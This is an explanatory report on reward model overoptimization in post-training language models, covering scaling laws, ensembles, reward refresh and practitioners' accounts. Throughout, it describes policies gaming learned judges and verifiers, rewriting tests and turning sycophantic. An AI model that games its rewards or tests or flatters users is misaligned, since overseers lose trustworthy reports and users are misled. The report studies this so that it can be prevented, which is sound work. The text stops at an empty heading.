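# Whether reward model overoptimization still limits the post-training of frontier language models

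## What reward model overoptimization is, and what it means for it to bind

Reward model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second neural network that they train to predict which answers people would prefer. If they push the language model hard enough towards a high score, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and described it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

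There is little doubt that reward model overoptimization occurs. It is harder to say whether it still limits the largest models, because it does the developer no harm if it would only set in after training ends. Answering that question requires some knowledge of how the training works, where the scores come from, and what determines which of several limits binds.

### From text predictor to assistant

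Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) to predict the next one. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model continues a passage rather than answering a question. In *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on the subject, Nathan Lambert describes a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then carried on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools.

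The classical recipe has a fixed order of stages, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the purpose of each in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and qualities like tone or tact have no single right answer to copy. People find it much easier to choose between two answers, so annotators do that many thousands of times, and their choices make up the preference data.

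In one pair of responses that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, longer answer, but the label does not record why. The reason could have been the correct name, the length, or the cautious tone, and a network trained on labels like this one may well learn to favor each of them to some degree.

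The reward model comes next. Developers usually build it from a language model, swapping the last layer for one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. They then fit it so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score means nothing by itself. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88%.

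The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each such adjustment is an RL step. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The standard recipe has therefore included a guard against overoptimization from the start. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, used roughly 10,000 written demonstrations, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts for RL.

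### Where else the score can come from

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers have found substitutes. One is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, labeling a dataset the size of InstructGPT's would cost at least $100,000 with humans and less than $1,000 with a model. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but carry their biases into all the data.

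Rubrics make the judge's job more specific. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the sum, often weighted, of the criteria that the judge marks as met. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Judges would rarely disagree about whether a response meets the criterion of exactly five distinct artefacts, but the criterion of engaging language that stimulates curiosity depends on the judge's taste.

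Reward models, LLM judges and rubric rewards all use scores from a neural network, so all of them are learned rewards. A verifier is instead a program that checks the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. The Tülu 3 project named training with verifiers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, and DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in 2025.

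Overoptimization can occur with verifiers as well as with human preferences, because code can pass every test in a suite and still fail on inputs that the suite leaves out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats human, AI and programmatic rewards as imperfect stand-ins for what the developer wants. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In one case it cites, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but often just listed each example's label, and the verifier accepted the list because it checked only the labels. A table in Lambert's opening lecture describes verifiers' reward as exact and lists overoptimization as the main challenge only for training on human preferences. But Lambert later describes, in *Lecture 9*, models exploiting graders and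 test harnesses instead of solving the task.

Still, gaming a verifier and overoptimizing a learned reward are different failures. Reward hacking, the general term for earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, covers both. It also covers tampering with an RL environment, the package of task, tools and reward that developers build for training agents. For example, an agent that can edit the test files may find it easier to rewrite a test than to pass it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing and safety, argues that researchers should not pool these mechanisms into one rate. Separating them is also useful in practice because they need different fixes. An engineer who finds a hole in a test suite can add a test or lock the file. Errors in a learned reward are harder to fix because they are spread through a network's weights, with no list to work through,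 and their worst effects appear on answers unlike any in its training data. Much of the public evidence on reward hacking concerns verifiers and environments, so it bears only indirectly on learned rewards.

### The proxy, the gold and the curve

Researchers measure overoptimization by comparing two rewards. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is a more trusted measure of quality that the developer keeps out of training and uses to check the proxy. Ideally the gold reward would come from a large panel of careful people, but consulting them throughout a run costs too much, so researchers use substitutes.

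Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with both. Gold reward rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization* that Anthropic researchers found a similar pattern in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar result for rubric rewards. It compares the judge that supplied the training reward with a stronger judge that did not, and finds that the policy learned to satisfy the training judge without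 writing better answers.

Each of these gold measures only approximates the true objective. A larger reward model can miss the same flaws as the proxy, and where it does, the gap between their scores will understate the damage from overoptimization.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. According to Lambert, an overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as the prompts it was trained on, but those scores are a flawed measure of response quality.

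Bias in the proxy is a natural candidate for why gold reward falls instead of just leveling off. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of the gold reward, a bias term, and random noise. The bias term includes preferences for things like long answers, flattery, or answers that vouch for their own correctness. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gold reward were also normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would raise gold reward by less than the score suggests but would never lower it. A fall therefore needs something more than this kind of noise. Early in training, some of the easiest ways to raise the score are real improvements. Once the policy has used those up, padding and flattery are easier,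 and past a certain amount they lower gold reward.

### When a limit binds

The word "binding" comes from constrained optimization, the mathematics of getting the best result within limits. Each limit has a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result would improve if that limit alone were loosened slightly. The shadow price of a non-binding constraint is zero, according to lecture notes for the University of Lisbon's *Applied Operations Research*. For example, a factory with idle machines gains nothing from buying another. Overoptimization is therefore a binding constraint on a training run if delaying it would give the developer a better model, but not if some other limit stops the run first.

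Suppose a lab has enough compute for 600 RL steps. It measures gold reward as the share of answers that careful experts prefer to the starting model's, so the run begins at 50%. With one reward model, gold reward rises to 58% at step 300 and falls to 53% by step 600. The lab does best to stop at step 300, with half its compute unused. Overoptimization binds in this case because more compute would not improve the result, but a reward model that stayed reliable for more steps could.

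Give the lab a better reward model, under which gold reward reaches 62% at step 600 and would peak at 64% at step 900. The run now ends because the compute runs out. Moving the peak from step 900 to step 1,200 would change nothing, provided the curve up to step 600 stayed as it was. Overoptimization does not bind here, although nobody has cured it. And if the lab later doubles its budget to 1,200 steps, the same reward model, with not one weight changed, becomes the limit. Labs have been putting more and more compute into post-training, so old evidence that overoptimization did not bind may simply have expired. (Much of the new compute has gone into training with verifiers, which makes the pressure on learned rewards hard to judge from totals.)

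Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a trade-off of this kind in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The achievable gain depends on either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence the developer allows, whichever is smaller. Extra labels therefore don't help when the divergence is the smaller of the two, and once it is the larger, further optimization adds no gain and risks doing harm. To support twice the divergence, a lab would have to square, or nearly square, the number of comparisons. This applies to labels collected before training starts, and fewer may be needed if the lab collects fresh labels on the policy's current outputs.

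### Weaker models and untrustworthy ones

Overoptimization can limit a model's capability or its safety. It binds in the capability-limiting sense when the training run has to stop early, or when it yields a weaker model than the same compute could have produced with a sounder reward. It binds in the safety-limiting sense when the run finishes and the model does well on benchmarks but has traits that make it unfit to release or trust, such as flattering users, hiding its mistakes, or habitually gaming tests.

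OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that overoptimization can cause a safety problem without halting training. According to Lambert, the training run looked healthy on the company's metrics and nothing forced it to stop. OpenAI shipped the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. The reward at fault came from a reward model that OpenAI had trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

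The reverse case is the lab above that stops at step 300 and releases the 58% model. That model may be perfectly honest and polite, but it is worse than it could have been, and nobody outside the company can tell. Because the press covers models that flatter people but not improvements that never happened, we should expect the public record to contain many more examples of the safety-limiting kind, whatever the true proportions are.

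A safety problem can also become a capability problem. If a lab ends its training runs early because longer ones produce models that flatter users, it gives up any capability gains from the longer runs.

### Three tests for the evidence

How training runs end is one sign of whether overoptimization binds at the frontier. It binds if developers stop because gold reward has started to fall or the policy has started gaming its reward, and it probably does not if they run out of money or time while quality is still rising. The openly documented Olmo 3.1 run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 28 days on 224 GPUs, is an example of the second case, since Lambert reports that performance was still rising when the team had to stop. This is weak evidence about learned rewards, however, because reasoning runs rely heavily on verifiers.

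The test also requires a measurement of gold reward. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, it is impossible to tell from the training record whether hacks are present. The record contains only the verifier's decisions to accept or reject and quantities derived from them. A run full of hacks and a run with none can therefore leave logs with the same statistical distribution, and in both cases the developer would see reward rise until the last step.

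A more direct test is to hold compute fixed and change the reward. If a better reward model or judge yields a better policy from the same number of steps, then reward quality is limiting the result. A better reward can do this by delaying the peak in gold reward or by improving the policy more per step from the start, but only the delay involves overoptimization. Distinguishing the two requires tracking gold reward over training with the worse reward to see whether it had already started to fall.

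Labs also spend money and labour on preventing gaming. Firms seldom pay to loosen a limit that doesn't hold them back, so heavy spending suggests that the limit would bind without it. Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and companies that build RL environments. They consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a mark of a good environment, and said that preventing hacking takes extensive iteration on both environments and tasks. They were describing the gaming of graders in general, which can be programs or LLM judges.

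Spending of this kind can remove the signs of overoptimization from the other evidence. In the earlier example, the reward model peaks at step 300. The lab can pause there and do a refresh, which means collecting new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model on them. If the refresh works, the run reaches step 600 with gold reward still rising. An observer who asks why the run ended will be told, correctly, that the budget ran out, although part of that budget was spent on the refresh.

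This is why "managed at a cost" is a different finding from "solved". If overoptimization were solved, a lab could drop the refreshes, the audits and the early stopping, and gold reward would keep rising through any run it could afford. If it is managed, the good results last only as long as the lab keeps up these measures. The KL penalty may be another measure it has to keep up. Lambert calls it the main defence, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it did no more for gold reward than early stopping would have done, a result they thought might depend on their settings. Lambert also holds that training on human preferences can never fully escape overoptimization, because a learned reward is always an approximation. That may be true in principle, but if gold reward peaked far enough beyond any affordable run, the problem would be solved in practice. Short of that, a lab that puts a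 fifth of its post-training effort into keeping its rewards accurate may never see a run fail, but it has a fifth less effort for everything else.

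## What practitioners say about how long a learned reward lasts

Practitioners mostly agree that a policy optimized hard enough will exploit a learned reward. They disagree about how soon that happens and how much longer training can continue after the reward is repaired. Their estimates range from about ten RL steps to a few thousand, and most come from podcasts, talks and social media posts, where speakers rarely say which training run they mean.

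### Karpathy's two estimates

Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, has given two widely differing figures. In August 2024 he posted *RLHF is just barely RL*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the classical recipe with a reward model. He was writing as an outsider, having left OpenAI that year and started an education company, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the post on 8 August, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it describes an older style of training.

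Karpathy asks readers to imagine training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with RLHF. People would make 100,000 comparisons between board positions, and the program would train against a reward model fitted to their choices. It would soon find bad positions that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data but happen to score very high. Karpathy thinks the same happens with language models. His example is an assistant that begins answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", which the reward model for some reason rates as excellent. He concludes that developers can run RLHF for a few hundred or a few thousand steps before having to stop.

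Karpathy gave a second, much lower figure in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why labs don't reward a model for each good step of its reasoning, instead of only for the final answer. Karpathy said many labs are trying to do this with LLM judges that grade partial solutions, but the policy is almost guaranteed to find flaws in the judge. He said this might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

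Karpathy's 2024 figure is for a reward model trained on human preferences, while his 2025 figure is for a language model prompted to mark solutions. He presented neither as a measurement, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

He did describe one failure in detail, from when he and his colleagues were training a policy on maths problems. An LLM judge read each solution and reported whether the "student" had done well. Training went well for a while, and then the reward jumped so much that the policy seemed to be solving every problem perfectly. When they read the solutions, they found that the judge was giving full marks to nonsense. A typical solution began sensibly, with something like adding two and three, and then broke down into "dhdhdhdh".

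Patel suggested that the policy had learned prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. Karpathy thought that explanation was too fancy, since the string contains no instructions. The judge's training data had included nothing like the string, so its score could have been anything, and it happened to be 100%. RL then made the string more common, as it would any output that scored well.

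Karpathy argued in both 2024 and 2025 that adding "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero would still leave infinitely many other adversarial examples, meaning plainly bad inputs that get a high score. He conceded to Patel that these would probably become harder and harder to find after a few rounds of retraining, but he wasn't certain, because the judge may have a trillion parameters.

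This is a first-hand account ("we were training"), but Karpathy didn't give a date or name the lab, and said only that the example was probably public. If the run took place at OpenAI, it happened before he left in 2024, and the judge was much weaker than the ones labs can use now. He also acknowledged that his view from outside is limited, saying of newer training methods that the labs are fairly closed and "who knows what they're doing now".

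### Sudden collapses and slow declines

Lambert, who has worked on openly documented models such as Tülu 3, describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs that is harder to notice than Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh", which anyone would spot after reading a few outputs. The run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, but scores on downstream evaluations, which separately test what the model is for, peak and then decline. By then the policy is getting reward from regions of the reward model that don't correspond to real use. Some of the symptoms he lists are as obvious as Karpathy's, such as an answer that just repeats the word "Javascript". Others are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, and these can look fine when read one at a time.

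Lambert gives no step count, but his account suggests that other people's counts may differ partly because they are timing different events. A developer who waits until the model produces gibberish will report that the reward lasted longer than one who watches for the peak in downstream scores.

Kyle Corbitt, the founder of OpenPipe, which trains custom models for businesses, saw a blatant collapse in one of his own projects. He collected about 100,000 stories from Hacker News, a site where users upvote links, and trained a reward model to predict a story's votes from its title and text. He then trained a language model to write titles for other stories, using the predicted votes as the reward. At first it learned real conventions of the site, such as capitalizing only the first letter of a title. Then the average predicted score jumped from about 3 to about 180. The model was now giving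 every story the same title, regardless of its content, saying that Google was laying off most of its workforce. Corbitt added an LLM judge that scored any title the story didn't support as zero, and he reports that training then went smoothly.

Corbitt has told this story in public at least twice, with different numbers. In the conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) described about 1,000 good steps and a jump around step 1,200. In May 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* (2026), he put the jump at about 100 steps, though he said he didn't remember exactly. The earlier figure deserves more trust because he was pointing at the reward curve when he gave it. Still, his two figures for his own run differ by roughly a factor of ten, so we shouldn't rely much on the difference between 20 steps and 200 in an unscripted interview.

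The talk also describes a case in which a program checked the answers. One of Corbitt's engineers was training a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The reward rose sharply around step 40. The verifier never checked that each group contained only four words, so the policy got a perfect score by putting every word in every group. This verifier failed far sooner than the Hacker News reward model did, at least according to the 2025 account.

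### Claims that the problem is under control

Corbitt also gives the most specific testimony that developers can manage the problem. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described how his team, now part of the cloud company CoreWeave, trains models for customers. They write down what a good output looks like, have an LLM judge score a batch of outputs, and show the customer some of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. If the customer disagrees with the scores, the team rewrites the judge's instructions. They then train for 30 or 40 steps and check again, because by then a hack that earns a lot of reward will appear in many of the outputs. They often find that the judge favors long answers. After three to eight of these short runs, they train for a few hundred or a few thousand more steps, until the reward levels off. Corbitt says the policy seems to run out of things to exploit once they have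 dealt with the obvious hacks.

This and Karpathy's infinite supply could both be right, though they seem to flatly contradict each other. Corbitt said in the 2025 talk that a policy will almost always find an exploit if it trains for long enough, but his runs end when the reward stops rising, which may happen before the policy finds the next one. In that case the judge still has flaws, but overoptimization doesn't limit the run, because the policy has already learned what it can from the task.

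His tasks also make this easier than it would be for a general assistant. Customers typically want a small model for a narrow job, such as answering support questions with three or four tool calls. The main example in Corbitt's talk was an assistant that answers questions about an email inbox, and the judge compared each response with a reference answer. Training took a model with 14 billion parameters to 96% accuracy, against 90% for OpenAI's much more expensive o3. A policy has far less to exploit when the judge only checks whether two answers match than when it has to assess whether a solution is any good. Corbitt also has a commercial interest, since he sells this service.

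Corbitt doesn't claim that his experience carries over to frontier labs. His runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so he can fix the judge and start again. A lab that discovers a subtly wrong reward at the end of a run costing hundreds of millions may have to wait until its next model to fix it. His sense is that reward hacks at that scale are still fairly easy to detect, but he was talking about other people's runs.

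The frontier-lab researchers who have spoken publicly are optimistic but much less specific. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* is an edited transcript of a MAD Podcast interview released on 21 May 2026. Dubois co-leads the OpenAI team that assembles and carries out the company's final post-training runs, so his knowledge is first-hand and recent. He said that OpenAI had taken RL methods developed for tasks with checkable answers and applied them to messy real-world work. He called model-as-a-judge methods absolutely critical, because better models make better teachers for the next ones. But he also said that domains with easily checked answers are still easier to train on, and that fewer and fewer people can evaluate the models in specialized areas. Those people's judgments are a lab's gold reward, and without them it is harder to notice that a judge model has stopped tracking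 quality.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed a similar view around March 2026. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he reported "very encouraging signs" for scaling RL in domains where success is harder to evaluate, but still called it a research challenge. Neither he nor Dubois said how long a judge lasts or how often OpenAI has to replace one.

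The boldest claim is a second-hand report that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that rated answers automatically, even for subjective tasks like creative writing. It appeared in The Decoder's 2025 article *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which drew on The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*. Despite its name, the verifier was almost certainly a learned reward if it graded creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three researchers from that project discuss using general-purpose RL on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal proof tools.

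That result is good evidence that RL can work without a program to check the output. It is weaker evidence that RL can work for taste or tact, because a proof is either valid or not, and a strong judge with enough time can usually determine which. The reporting doesn't cover how many training steps the "universal verifier" lasted or how much repair it needed.

In the notes to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor*, the former Meta researcher credits rubrics as the driving force behind projects like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports. He also sees a crisis in evaluation, with too few good tests for frontier tasks. Rubrics could be this useful and still need constant revision.

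Other OpenAI staff sound more wary. Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher there, spoke on Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025) in December 2025. He places rewards on a spectrum of trust, with human preferences below the solution to a polynomial, and thinks researchers should pay more attention to what happens under heavy optimization. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that reward models "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand", including a bias towards sycophancy. They present a method for turning a reward model into a readable rubric, which suggests that the lab does not fully trust the original.

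There is a fair amount of public evidence that learned rewards are useful at the frontier, but very little that they now last through long runs without repair. The closest is Corbitt's account, which concerns small models and begins with several rounds of repair.

### Why the step counts differ a hundredfold

Part of the gap between Karpathy's 20 steps and Corbitt's few thousand may arise because the amount of training in an RL step varies between runs. Batch sizes differ enormously, and a run of 20 steps with 6,400 answers each gives the judge as many answers to score (128,000) as a run of 2,000 steps with 64 answers each. The learning rate and any KL penalty also affect how far each step moves the policy. KL divergence would be a better unit than steps for comparing runs, but none of these speakers gives it.

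People working at frontier labs are best placed to know how long a learned reward lasts, but they are the least free to discuss it. Dubois said he couldn't discuss which RL methods OpenAI uses, and McGrath joked that when he meets friends from Anthropic and DeepMind, they all say they are working on "stuff and things". People who have left can speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date. Collapses are probably also overrepresented in practitioners' accounts, because a policy that writes "dhdhdhdh" makes a better anecdote than a judge that worked for 800 uneventful steps.

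For these reasons I'd put little weight on any particular number here. The disagreement over how much each repair delays the next exploit is more useful. Suppose a policy finds its first exploit at step 20. If each repair doubles the time to the next exploit, six repairs are enough for a run of 1,280 steps. If each repair adds only 20 steps, the same run needs 63 repairs. Karpathy's concession that exploits probably get harder to find suggests the first case, as does Corbitt's experience on narrow tasks. Nobody has given figures for a general assistant.

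Labs can still make this kind of repair when full training runs are expensive, because they can do trial runs first. Dubois said his team runs experiments that let colleagues iterate on something representative of the final model, and that late-stage changes take days to try rather than months. Corbitt's short runs would fit easily into that process. But the full run may last longer or start from a stronger model, and the model may then find exploits that never came up in the trials.

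## Controlled experiments on reward models, ensembles and refresh

Researchers can measure how much extra training each fix allows if they use models small enough to overoptimize on purpose. They train a policy well past the point where a lab would stop, score it with a gold reward along the way, then change one thing and repeat the run. Most of these experiments follow the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in October 2022. The rewards are learned, with one exception in the study by Wen and colleagues, discussed below.

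### The 2022 scaling law

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either RL or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so the policy's weights never change.

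Gold reward followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For RL, the curve was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and log is the natural logarithm. R rises faster when α is larger, and the proxy's errors slow that rise sooner when β is larger. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

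To find the peak, set the slope of R to zero. The slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Gold reward therefore peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and substituting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd*.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to about 3.1 and moves to d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. A policy trained that far against the worse reward model would have a gain of only about 0.7. In the experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training against the better reward model could therefore run for a little over twice as many steps before the gain peaked. But the formula has a peak for any β above zero, so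 a better reward model would only delay overoptimization.

Larger proxies had a lower β in these experiments, while α did not change with proxy size. More preference data also helped, although its effect on the two coefficients was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not help.

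Aouad and colleagues have since found that, in their experiments, the highest gold reward a developer can reach rises very slowly with more data, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons gives about half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. They tested this with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled answers to approximate RL, but did not train any policies.

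Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure and found that the same RL formula fits these methods well.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty worked only as well as early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, because a penalized policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL distance without any measurable gain in gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a plausible reason: the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but doesn't correct errors in the reward. The paper also cites two large RL recipes that dropped the penalty.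 Both were for reasoning, and at least one used programmatic rewards, so they don't show that a lab can safely drop the penalty when the reward is learned.

### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, another trained slightly differently may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

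Suppose four of the five reward models in an ensemble score a bad answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1, which still looks good. The minimum is −3, and the mean minus half the variance is −1, so either of these rules gives the policy little incentive to produce similar answers. The three rules differ in how heavily they penalize disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three as limits or approximations of a single pessimistic formula.

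Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues also ran their experiments with 25% of the labels flipped. With best-of-n sampling from as many as 12,500 answers per prompt, neither of the two cautious rules showed any overoptimization, but the plain mean did on noisy labels. The ensembles ended with up to about 75% more gold reward than a single reward model on noisy labels, and up to about 30% more on clean ones.

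Overoptimization was harder to prevent in RL. Over 3,000 steps, the cautious ensembles reduced it but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. This penalty caused almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. The KL penalty thus appears more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

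Two months later, researchers at Google got less promising results using preferences from real people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Accuracy on such comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave once a policy optimizes against it.

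An ensemble works only if its members disagree in this way, and members that share their pretraining disagree less. When best-of-n sampling was used to summarize Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining is hard for a frontier lab to justify, because pretraining even one large model is a major expense.

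Eisenstein and colleagues also found several reward hacks that no ensemble prevented. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were in list format, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. After RL against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Policies trained to summarize well doubled the length of their summaries. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

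Cautious scoring doesn't help with errors that all the members share. If all five members score a needless list at 2, the mean is 2, the minimum is 2 and the variance is zero, so a developer couldn't detect the error from the scores. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in its training data. Far from that boundary, where RL moves the policy's answers, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, and the trained policy converges on the members' average preference, including any bias in it.

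The two studies may disagree partly because they used different gold measures. Coste and colleagues relied on a gold reward model, which can share the proxies' flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues used two gold measures, and found less hacking with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies than with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. Experiments that use a gold reward model probably make ensembles look somewhat better than they are.

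### Refresh, in theory and over four rounds

The scaling law makes an optimistic prediction about refreshing the reward model. Suppose a lab divides a run into k equal legs and starts each one with a reward model trained on the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same for every leg and that the distances simply add up. The total gain is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

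Under this formula, k legs make the peak gain k times as large and place it k times as far from the starting policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four legs would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to about 7.2, and each new reward model would add as much as the one before it. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expected it to fail once the legs became too many or too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small open models. In each round they collected 1,000 new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, labelled by a gold model, then trained a new reward model and did 6,000 steps of RL. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, whether they trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far,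 a sample of them, or only the newest.

Refresh clearly works, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. The gains shrank even though the later reward models' scores stayed closer to the gold reward than the earlier ones' had. Some of the slowdown may reflect what a policy with 410 million parameters can do, in which case the reward was no longer the main limit.

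The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model four times as much data as well as fresher data. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so fresher data helps even when the amount stays the same.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways to start the policy in each new round. Returning to the original fine-tuned model each time was the most reliable, even though it discards all earlier RL training. When they continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's outputs had become less varied, which left RL with little to select from, and a better reward model could not reverse this. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady gains but did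 not fix the worst runs.

This result counts against the assumption that each round of training can continue from where the last one ended. The test isn't quite fair, though, because the runs lasted a fixed 6,000 steps and many had passed their peak before the refresh. A lab that monitors gold reward could refresh earlier and start the next round with a better policy. The experiment does suggest that refreshing late wastes far more work than refreshing early, because the lab may have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

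### Newer methods from 2026

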